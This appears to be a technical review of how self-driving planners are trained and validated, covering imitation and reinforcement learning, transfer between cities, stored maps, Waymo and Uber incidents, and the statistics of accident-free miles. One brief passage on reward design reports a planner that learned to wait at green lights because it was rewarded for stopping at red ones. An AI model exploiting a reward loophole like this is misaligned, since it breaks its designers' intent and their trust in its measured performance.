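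The quality of the expert's corrections matters as much as where they come from. In a trial run, about 30% of a standard software expert's corrections from just before a collision would still have led to one. Zhong and colleagues hid from their own expert the vehicles that SimLingo's camera could not see. This was part of the reason it drove worse than the standard expert, but SimLingo learned more from it.

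Gao and colleagues compared natural mistakes with artificial ones. They trained a lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, first on human drives and then with a form of DAgger in the AlpaSim simulator. These two steps raised the share of turns it passed in AlpaSim from 19% to 51% and then to 76%. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the three simulators.

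Next they pushed the car off its path at junctions and trained the model to return. It recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model without this training. But it did not get better at ordinary turns on any of the three simulators, and it got worse on one. At least for this model, states that a tester invents are apparently not a good substitute for those the planner reaches itself.

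### Reinforcement learning in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the planner learns by driving in a simulator and receiving rewards for good results, so all its training data come from its own driving. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a small network for staying close to the position and speed of the recorded human driver. A simulated drive ended if the car left the road, hit something or strayed too far. On Val14 with reactive traffic, the network scored 86.5 when trained this way and 32.4 when trained only to imitate recorded actions.

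That 54-point difference is probably larger than most developers would see, because plain imitation is a weak baseline. When Canevaro and colleagues applied their method to parts of three stronger planners that already had better training, the improvement was only 1.3 to 5.3 points. Still, the comparison shows that a network with enough capacity to drive well can fail because of how it was trained. Information about the car's own motion also helped DriveMLP, although it tends to harm planners that learn only from recorded drives.

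*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner with rewards, without imitating human drives. The planner was rewarded for progress along the route, lost some of that reward for offences such as speeding, and had its drive ended after a collision. With 500 million training samples, it scored 91.3 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. This was the best result for a learned planner at the time, but the rule-based PDM-Closed had scored slightly higher two years earlier.

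Rewards can also have loopholes. With an older, more complicated reward, a planner sometimes learned to wait at green lights because it earned points for standing still at red ones. CaRL's simpler reward removes this loophole, since a waiting car makes no progress.

All of these methods still depend on the simulator. DriveMLP and Validity Learning train with replayed traffic, so the planner never learns how people respond to it. Validity Learning also checks a path for only 3 seconds, and a path that is safe for that long may lead into a construction site that the car cannot get out of. CaRL and DriveMLP receive the true positions of other road users, so their scores don't include the effects of missing a pedestrian. Training from camera images would include these effects, but *OPTED* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute when images must be rendered for every step.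 It therefore trains a teacher without images, which then corrects the camera-based planner in the states that planner reaches.

Simulators also differ, and planners do best in the one their developers used. In Gao and colleagues' tests, five planners passed an average of 64% of turns on the simulator their developers had trained them on or reported results for, and 36% on the other two. Gao and colleagues' own planner passed 76% of turns on AlpaSim, where it was trained, but 56% and 47% on the other two.

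## Does a system that works in one city work in the next, and does it need a stored map?

Planners do best in the simulator their developers used, and they tend to do best in the cities their training data came from. A company expanding to a new city has to find out how much worse its system performs there, and whether a stored map of that city would reduce the loss.

### What changes between cities?

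Road layout differs between cities, so a planner trained on right-angled junctions may encounter roundabouts, hairpin bends or streets too narrow for two cars. This is mostly covariate shift, as in the first section's roundabout example.

Which side of the road to drive on is a harder case. An unmarked two-way street can look almost the same in Boston and Singapore, but a car must keep right in one and left in the other. For a planner that doesn't know which country it is in, this comes close to concept shift, since similar inputs need opposite outputs. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) show a planner trained in Singapore controlling four cars on a simulated Boston street. It keeps left, so one car drifts into the oncoming lane and hits another head-on after 3.6 seconds. None of the four reaches its goal.

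Signs, buildings, vegetation and light also look different from city to city, which matters most for cameras. Traffic differs too. In *Wayve*, a 2026 City AM interview, the British self-driving company of that name estimates that London has 20 times as much "dynamic construction" as San Francisco and ten times as many vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians. Local driving habits are harder to count, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a map can capture them. Maps also vary, and may leave out kerbside parking or car park entrances.

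### Open-loop tests between Boston and Singapore

Many transfer experiments use nuScenes because its drives come from just these two cities. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports one of them.

 

In this experiment, a planner called SparseDrive was trained only on the Boston drives. Its average L2 error was 0.61 m in Boston. In Singapore, it was 1.06 m in One-North, 1.08 m in Queenstown and 1.32 m in Holland Village. The collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts. A method that adjusts the network during use removed between a tenth and a third of the added L2 error.

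Not all of that increase comes from the change of city. If the Boston figure comes from the standard validation scenes, most of the Boston test streets were also in the training data, so the two tests differ both in city and in whether the training data included their streets. A third test, on Boston streets outside the training data, would separate the two effects.

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, tested transfer in both directions and tried to reduce the loss. Their method adds a codebook of 7,168 recorded paths to an existing planner. Each path is paired with a list of numbers that describes the kind of scene it suits. For a new scene, a statistical model called a Gaussian process compares the planner's description of the scene with those in the codebook, blends the paths that match best, and estimates how uncertain the result is. During training, the planner learns to match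 these blended paths, most strongly where the uncertainty is low.

The table shows the open-loop results for SparseDrive.

| Version | Data from the new city | Boston to Singapore: L2 error, collisions | Singapore to Boston: L2 error, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 0.90 m, 0.17% | 1.01 m, 0.24% |
| RoCA | none | 0.79 m, 0.15% | 0.89 m, 0.16% |
| RoCA | images | 0.71 m, 0.13% | 0.69 m, 0.12% |
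| Ordinary fine-tuning | images and driven paths | 0.54 m, 0.11% | 0.67 m, 0.12% |
| RoCA | images and driven paths | 0.49 m, 0.10% | 0.51 m, 0.10% |

RoCA helps without any data from the new city, but adding such data helps more. A small amount can be enough if developers choose it well. When Yasarla and colleagues used only the 5% of Singapore samples with the highest uncertainty, RoCA reached an L2 error of 0.67 m. Ordinary fine-tuning on a random 5% reached 0.89 m, hardly better than no adaptation.

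The collision rates are less informative. VAD, the other planner in the study, collided in 0.22% of Boston samples after training only in Singapore. A version trained on both cities collided in 0.39% of all validation samples. Leaving Boston out of the training data is unlikely to have made VAD safer there, so the Boston scenes were probably easier. Open-loop tests may also understate how much performance drops in a new city, because SparseDrive receives ego status, which helps equally on straight roads in any city.

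### Which parts of the system lose most?

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CityTransfer-Bench, which trains models on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tests them on the Boston part. It covers object detection, planning and segmentation, in which a network labels each part of a view from above. All three tests are open-loop.

| Training data | Detection mAP | Segmentation score | L2 error | Collisions |
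|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.87 m | 0.37% |
| Singapore | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.05 m | 0.44% |
| Singapore, plus images in Boston's style | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.98 m | 0.35% |

Segmentation worsened most and planning least, which is consistent with how little open-loop planning scores depend on the cameras. The gaps are probably larger than the change of city alone would cause, because the models in the first row had more than twice as much training data, including some from Boston.

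The third row suggests that visual style causes part of the gap. Qian and colleagues generated images that keep the road layout and vehicle positions of a Singapore scene but look like Boston. Pretraining on them closed almost half of the gap in detection but less than a quarter of the gap in segmentation. Some of the improvement came from the additional training itself, because generated images in Singapore's own style also raised both scores slightly. The remaining gap presumably comes partly from differences that a change of style can't remove, such as the shape of the roads. Cars in the generated images also still drive on the left.

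### A better open-loop score and worse driving

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuned a planner on three of nuPlan's four cities and tested it in the fourth, then repeated this for each city. Fine-tuning on the three American cities reduced the planner's average lateral offset in Singapore from 8.64 to 5.60 m, although Americans drive on the opposite side of the road.

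Lateral offset is the furthest the planned path moves sideways, within 8 seconds, from the line of the lane where the car starts. It does not measure error against a recorded path, so a correct left turn has a large offset, and a planner that drove straight on at every junction would score close to zero.

In nuPlan's reactive closed-loop simulator, the fine-tuned planner's Singapore score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. The fine-tuned planners did worse than the original in all four cities, and the difference was statistically significant in three, so a developer with only the open-loop result would have installed the worse planner.

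Li and colleagues found more extreme cases on three maps of places in Japan. One method, which adjusts the network during use, reduced the offset to 3.37 m, but only because the planner had begun to produce nearly the same path for every scene. Another produced plans that moved the car forward just 12 m in 8 seconds.

### Learning a city from its map

The usual way to prepare for a new city is to record human drivers there first. Wang and colleagues point to Waymo, which announced such drives in Tokyo in 2025. Their own method, NOMAD, needs only the new city's lane map, its speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density:

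1. A planner learns to imitate human drivers in the first city.
2. A program places cars on the new city's map and gives each one a destination.
3. Copies of the planner drive all the cars. Each earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. A penalty for departing from the original planner's behaviour keeps the driving humanlike.

This took a billion simulated steps, or 72 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues then ran closed-loop tests on 9-second scenarios recorded in Singapore. The Boston planner reached its destination in 42% of cases without adaptation and in 87–94% with NOMAD, depending on which stage of training they tested.

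| Boston planner in Singapore | Before | After NOMAD |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Left the road, with or without a collision | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Collided, on or off the road | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% |

Most of the original failures involved leaving the road, so the planner struggled mainly with the new road layout, not the other drivers. Singapore's map was essential to the improvement, since the same self-play on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore. Adding 3,200 recorded human drives from Singapore improved the result only modestly.

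Only part of the jump from 42% to about 90% comes from the difference between the cities. A planner that imitated Singapore drivers, without self-play, reached only 55% in Singapore, so changing city made a difference of about 13 points for plain imitation. Much of the remaining gain comes from a better training method.

The test also left out much of what makes a new city difficult. The planner received the positions of nearby vehicles and lanes directly, so it could not miss a sign or a pedestrian. In the main test, it also controlled all the moving vehicles, so it interacted with copies of itself rather than with Singapore's drivers. Wang and colleagues say their results do not show that a planner is ready for the road.

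### Is variety worth more than volume?

If developers cannot train in every city, they might at least choose varied ones. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) reports that training on 63,000 varied scenarios gave better results than training on 200,000 from a single dataset. The model predicts how traffic will develop and is scored on its average "surprise", the difference between its prediction and what happened. The test scenarios came from Miami and Austin, in Argoverse 2.

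| Training scenarios | Source | Surprise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 63,000 | nuPlan | 0.273 |
| 63,000 | nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 0.228 |
| 200,000 | Argoverse 2 | 0.264 |
| 263,000 | nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 0.236 |

The main comparison is weak. The result for 200,000 scenarios comes from one training run that became unstable, and Jaiswal advises caution about it. The mixed set also contains training data from the same dataset as the test, so its advantage over nuPlan alone is little evidence of how a system would perform in unseen cities. nuPlan covers several cities on two continents, although the comparison counts it as one geography.

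Another problem with the score is that it measures surprise in each model's own internal representation of the scene, not in metres, so a model that represented all scenes alike would have zero measured surprise. The study also doesn't test planning in either open or closed loop. Varied data may well be better than more of the same, but this experiment can't establish that.

### Driving without a map in 500 cities

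Wayve has the most extensive road evidence for driving in new places without HD maps. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes driving in 90 cities in 90 days with one model that the company did not retrain or fine-tune for any region. By then its cars had driven more than 10,000 supervised hours on this tour, about half in dense urban areas. Wayve (2026) puts the total for the year at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, and calls the driving "zero-shot".

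Zero-shot here means that the model wasn't fine-tuned for the city, though it may still have had data from there. City AM reported that Wayve tested in these cities without first collecting local data, but according to the company's own breakdown of the first 90, it had no earlier data from only some of them, 14% or about 13 cities. It had a small amount of data from partners for another 47%, and its test cars had already driven in most of the rest.

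The tour shows that one model can operate on very different roads with a human supervisor. Wayve's article doesn't give the rate of human takeovers, either overall or for the 13 cities without training data, so it is unclear how safely the model drove. The rate for those 13 cities would be the most useful, because they come closest to a geographically disjoint test on real roads.

Wayve's earlier move to the United States suggests that local data still matter. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company's model was approaching its British level of performance after 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that training on a mix of British and American data consistently lowered the model's loss. These results, which are Wayve's own, support its claim that a model can adapt quickly, but they also suggest that a validation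 result from Britain would have overstated the model's initial performance in America.

### What can a stored map add?

Supporters of stored maps say that a map tells a car what lies ahead and gives it a second source of information if a camera fails. Critics say that someone has to survey every street and keep the map up to date, and that a system built around the map cannot leave the mapped area. Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* advertises the company's software as "mapless" for this reason, saying it can expand easily to new roads and cities.

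A stored map does not have to be an HD map. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gave planners ordinary Google Street View images of the road ahead. The system stored one image description for every 5 m of lane, which took 939 MB for 6.5 km². As the car drives, it retrieves the next 20 descriptions along its route, covering about 100 m. In one left turn, adding these images lowered the planner's average speed from 24.2 to 18.2 km/h, apparently because they showed a pedestrian crossing that the cameras could not yet see.

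They tested four planners on the hard version of NAVSIM-v2. Its first stage uses recorded scenes, and its second uses synthetic images from positions the recorded car did not reach. The planners do not drive continuously in either stage, so this is not a full closed-loop test. The last two columns give second-stage scores, and higher is better in every column.

| Planner | Overall score, without and with stored images | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the drivable area |
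|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.7 → 32.4 | 79.4 → 78.8 | 68.3 → 76.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 26.3 → 30.1 | 81.3 → 83.9 | 72.6 → 75.3 |
| GTRS-Dense | 44.9 → 48.6 | 91.2 → 89.5 | 89.2 → 90.0 |
| DrivoR | 48.9 → 49.6 | 91.8 → 87.2 | 89.4 → 89.9 |

All four planners' overall scores rose, by 1.4% to 31.2%, but three of the planners became worse at avoiding collisions in the second stage. Old street images show the road's layout but not current traffic. The two best planners also made more progress with the images, so they may have driven faster or less cautiously when they had more information about the road. For a safety case, the fall in DrivoR's collision-avoidance score from 91.8 to 87.2 matters more than its small overall gain.

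The case for using stored images as a backup for the live cameras is stronger. With heavy artificial mud on the cameras, GTRS-Dense lost 53% of its score without the stored images and 33% with them.

Yeon and colleagues also replaced the stored images with images from 500 m away. A version of the planner whose only memory was the stored images lost 19.6% of its score and did worse than a planner without stored images. Their full design has a second memory, which holds general values learned in training that don't depend on the place. This design lost only 6.8%, because the network shifted almost all its attention to the general memory. An image of the right street from before the roadworks would be a harder and more realistic test, since an image from the wrong street is fairly easy to reject.

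Aerial images can help with online mapping. Mazumder and Flohr (2026), in *SatMap*, added them to MapTR and raised its score from 50.3 to 67.8 mAP, above the 62.5 of a version with lidar. They used the original nuScenes split, in which most test streets are also training streets, so the gain on new streets could be much smaller. Adding an SD map instead did not help (49.4 mAP), which agrees with the earlier finding that SD maps make little difference close to the car.

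SatMap improved on MapTR by 14.0 points in sunshine and 19.7 under cloud, but by only 3.4 in rain. This is surprising because rain does not affect an aerial photograph taken on another day, so the photograph should help most when the cameras are wet. Mazumder and Flohr conclude that the aerial images cannot fully make up for poor camera images. Before counting a second source of information as a backup, developers need to test directly whether the network can use it when the first one fails.

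### Does removing the map remove the problem?

Wayve says its model doesn't memorise routes. The car has no stored HD map, but a network can learn particular streets without one. MapTR, which receives no map, drew a hidden side road on a street that was in its training data. Any company's network could learn streets this way if it is trained repeatedly in one city.

The Next Web reports that Wayve launched its robotaxi service with Uber in London in September 2026, without HD maps. Wayve has trained its system on London's roads since 2018, so a good safety record there would not show how safe the system is in a city where it has not been trained. Starting in a familiar city is still sensible, and the training may have taught the model general skills that it also uses elsewhere.

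A network's memory of a street is also harder to correct than a stored map, because developers have to collect new recordings and retrain the network, which can change how it drives in other places. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their planner on 20 scenes from a new area without measures to prevent forgetting, its lateral offsets in the four original areas rose by a combined 17 to 38 m. Mixing in 200 old scenes kept the increase to about 0.9 m. A developer who updates a network for one city therefore needs to test it again in the others.

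Another advantage of stored maps for validation is that a tester can remove or replace them. Yeon and colleagues measured how much their planner relied on stored images by swapping them for the wrong ones. A tester can't do this with streets memorized in a network's weights, because there is no separate input to change. The tester has to compare the network's driving on familiar and unfamiliar streets of similar layout, which is possible only if the developer has recorded where the training data came from.

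## What has gone wrong on public roads?

Most of the failures described so far happened in simulators or on recorded drives, but similar failures have happened in traffic. Most of the cases below involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which runs the leading driverless service in the United States.

When a US manufacturer finds a safety defect, it has to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The causes given in the report are the manufacturer's own findings. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where the cars may drive, rather than a workshop repair. Because the cars share their software, a defect found in one normally affects them all. In its recalls of May and June 2026, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect.

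### Thirteen entries into closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 fifth-generation robotaxis that could use freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into construction zones and mentions "other events" without describing them. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into an adjacent lane that was closed for construction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger whose car sped up in a construction zone that month while police chased it.

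Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It doesn't say how many of the seven entries each cause explains. For Phoenix, it says only that the cars did not recognize the signs. The filing does not mention the stored map, so these entries are not evidence of an outdated map, although a map could include a planned closure.

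The two causes can lead to the same behaviour. In a much simplified planner (not Waymo's), let p be the probability that the planner assigns to a lane being closed, Z the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and H the penalty for staying near some other hazard. The car enters the lane if

p × Z < H

With Z = 100 and H = 20, the car enters only if it has largely failed to recognize the closure (p below 0.2). If Z is 15 instead, the car enters even when it is certain that the lane is closed. A perception test would detect only the first fault.

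These entries are mainly evidence against the third assumption, that tests and deployment share one distribution, because Waymo's tests had apparently not covered such closures well enough. They also show why the second assumption matters. The 13 entries come from only three dates, and cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the entries may be little better than three independent observations for estimating how often the software fails.

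After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, then restricted it again on 19 May. It began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones better, prioritise those zones over other hazards and slow down whenever they might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that entered a zone anyway.

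Waymo told NHTSA in a filing that it had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. Both dates may be right if the return was gradual.

### The same failure in November

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents after the June update, between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo made a change meant to reduce how often its cars encountered closed freeway lanes. Three days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

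California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates the two incidents behind the ban to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered a construction zone, apparently in a separate event from the one on 9 November. In the second, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police use their vehicles rather than cones to hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove on the shoulder.

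Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states too, and on 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, this time including its sixth-generation cars. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent one.

The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Repairs after an incident can easily violate the first assumption, that test samples are independent of training samples. If developers change the software until it handles the 13 recorded entries correctly, replaying those recordings gives little evidence of how it will handle the next closure. The June filing doesn't describe how Waymo tested its update, so it is unclear whether Waymo did this. A stronger test would use closures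 that weren't used in the repair, with different signs, cones and surrounding traffic.

### A flood that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* places the event in San Antonio. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on. Nobody was hurt.

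Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), dated 6 May, the company describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads, and it leaves the field for the cause blank. Slowing down is the right response to most water on a road, so one possible explanation is that the planner was tested mainly on wet roads and puddles and seemed to handle water well. In that case the third assumption failed, because deployment included deep water that was rare or absent in the tests. But perception worked, so the car would have passed a test that only checked whether it detected floods.

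Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The map was part of the remedy, but the filing doesn't list it as a cause. In the first section's equation, this remedy lowers the deployment risk R by changing which situations the cars meet, and leaves the system f unchanged.

That can be done within hours, whereas new software takes weeks, but the restrictions only work if someone can predict where the water will be. An underpass that floods in heavy rain can be marked on a map in advance, but a street that floods when a water main bursts on a dry day can't. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April restrictions had missed some floods. Waymo was still developing the final remedy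 when it filed the recall report.

### A pole with no kerb in front of it

The stored map does appear in the stated cause of an older recall. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo on its way to collect a passenger was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph (13 km/h). The alley's poles stood at road level, with no kerb in front of them. The following month, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 672 vehicles.

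In that recall, Waymo said that the software had given the pole too low a damage score, which estimates how much harm a collision with an object would do. The map also lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley. The map was incomplete, rather than outdated in the sense described in the earlier section on changed roads.

On most streets, a kerb on the map would probably have kept the car away from a pole even with the wrong damage score. A correct map can therefore hide a weakness in perception throughout testing, until the car reaches a place where the map has a gap. The third assumption fails here again, since alleys without kerbs were presumably rare in the tests.

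Waymo corrected both the damage scores and the map. A mapped edge protects the car only where someone has added one, whereas a better damage score should help beside any pole. To check that the new damage score works by itself, a tester would have to remove the edge from the map and drive the alley again.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

In other cases, the developers made wrong assumptions about how people behave. In the best-known case, an Uber test car with a safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk.

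The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 m away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

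The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The software's design is therefore only part of the official explanation, but it is the part relevant to validation.

People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so the design left out a common and foreseeable part of the deployment distribution. If the developers had also left such crossings out of their test cases, running more tests would not have revealed the fault. An accurate map wouldn't have helped either, since it would have correctly shown no crosswalk at that spot.

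Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. It later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and removed a one-second delay before emergency braking.

### An officer hidden from view

A Waymo made a related mistake in May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the November recalls, gives the most detailed account. The car recognized an officer's signal to stop and stopped, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably covers the same collision. It describes an 8 mph crash in Austin that caused property damage but no reported injuries.

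Waymo says its software stopped applying the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Like Uber's software, it lost information it had already gathered.

The case illustrates the second assumption. Suppose a tester scores each frame of this scene separately. The car stops in the frames that show an officer signalling, which is correct. It drives in the frames that show a clear junction and no officer, which would be correct at most junctions. The tester can see its mistake only by treating the frames as a sequence, because the officer's earlier signal determines what the car should do in the later ones.

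According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. It has identified no other collision with the same cause.

Waymo's cars have also moved too early around school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company acknowledges that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would move again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles. One possible reading is that a rule suited to ambulances may have led the cars to move too early near buses.

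Waymo had updated the whole fleet by November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the reported incidents had come after it (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the update was useless, because the fleet had grown and the cars may have passed far more school buses in the year after the update than before it.

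### One power failure, many stopped cars

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as an all-way stop, but many of them stopped and stayed there.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian article based on Fast Company's study of city records, reports nearly 1,600 robotaxi stops of two minutes or longer on the day the traffic lights failed. Workers had to remove about 60 cars by hand. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and another delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A fire crew on its way to the substation lost several minutes freeing a stuck car.

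The figure of 1,600 stops comes from public hearings, not a technical investigation like the NTSB's, so the cause is less certain than in the Tempe case. According to GSMinfo, the cars stopped because they do so in any situation they cannot resolve. They then sent requests for help to remote staff, who received more than they could answer.

Stopping to ask for help is a reasonable plan for one car, but whether it works for a fleet depends on how many cars need help at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, where each needs help during 1 minute in 400, two cars need help at any moment on average. If their problems are independent, the chance that ten or more need help at the same moment is about 1 in 20,000, so a team that can handle ten requests at once is almost always large enough. But if a power failure leaves a tenth of the fleet needing help, that team receives 80 requests together.

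Here the second assumption fails in deployment. Testing one car at a time at a dead traffic light, even thousands of times, would not reveal the problem, because it depends on what the other cars are doing. A blackout also disables the traffic lights that planners normally rely on, so the third assumption fails too.

Waymo suspended service in San Francisco that day at the mayor's request. Since then, the city has used geofences (virtual boundaries) to keep robotaxis away from large events. The mayor has also backed state and national standards for how driverless cars should behave in emergencies. These measures restrict where the cars go or set requirements for operators, but they don't by themselves change how a car handles a dead traffic light.

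### Eleven entries out of how many closures?

None of these cases gives a failure rate, because nobody outside the company knows how often the cars met the same conditions and handled them well. The 11 entries between 1 October and 9 November would mean a failure rate of about 1 in 9 if Waymo's cars encountered 100 freeway closures in that period, but about 1 in 9,000 if they encountered 100,000.

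This also makes it hard to judge the June update. The first recall lists 13 entries over 38 days and the second lists 11 over 40 days. Entries per 1,000 recalled vehicles fell by about a quarter, from 3.4 to 2.5. But Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first period, the second recall includes another generation of vehicles, and both sets of entries are clustered. The true failure rate per closure could have fallen a great deal or risen.

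Raw crash counts can be misleading. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Incidents also appear in reports only if someone notices them. Police saw the car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol, and a video of it spread online. A car that drives through an empty closed lane at 3 a.m. may leave no record except in the company's own logs. The reports also omit the pedestrians who crossed safely outside a crosswalk and the dead traffic lights that cars handled correctly. A tester would need those numbers to know how dangerous each faulty assumption was.

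## How much do accident-free miles prove when conditions change?

Operators usually report their cars' total driving in miles. Millions of miles with few accidents are stronger evidence of safety if the miles are independent of each other and future driving resembles them.

### Where the 275 million miles come from

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a fatality to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. Their benchmark was the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let p be the pfm, here the probability of a fatality per mile:

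1. The chance of driving one mile without a fatality is 1 − p.
2. If every mile is independent and has the same p, the chance of driving n such miles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The tester wants this chance to be only 5% for a car that is exactly as dangerous as the benchmark, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 with p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.
4. Solving for n gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years. The resulting "95% confidence" means that a car with a worse rate would have had a fatality by then at least 95% of the time, not that the car is 95% likely to be safe. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, n accident-free miles rule out a pfm above roughly 3/n at that confidence level.

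Less serious accidents are more frequent, so they need fewer miles. Estimating a rate, or showing an improvement on human drivers, needs many more.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
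| Detect a rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A single fatality along the way would raise the 275 million to about 435 million, by the usual formula for rare events.

Multiplying the chances in step 2 requires the miles to be independent. Using a single p also requires that neither the software nor the driving conditions change, during the test or afterwards. Kalra and Paddock concluded that even under these favourable assumptions, nobody can prove safety by test driving alone.

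### When one failure makes the next more likely

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that miles are independent. It uses Klotz's statistical model, which has two unknowns: p, the probability of failure per mile (pfm), and λ, the probability of a failure in a mile when the previous mile had one. The miles are independent if λ equals p, and failures cluster if λ is larger.

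In this model, the chance that a failure follows a good mile is about p × (1 − λ), so the tester needs about 275 million / (1 − λ) miles. That is 550 million miles if λ is 0.5 and 2.75 billion if λ is 0.9. Failures arrive in runs that average 2 miles in the first case and 10 in the second, so the same pfm produces fewer runs, and a test is more likely to miss them all. This is the effective sample size problem again. A single car is very unlikely to have fatal crashes in successive miles, but cars with the same software can repeat a mistake at the same place on the same day, as they did before the freeway recalls.

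An assessor doesn't know λ. In Salako and Zhao's vehicle example, the car must have a pfm of at most 10⁻⁸, about the human rate, while its developers have aimed for 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor has some confidence that they succeeded and some doubt that the miles are independent. The method finds the lowest confidence compatible with these beliefs and the test results. Accident-free miles at first raise this confidence but eventually lower it.

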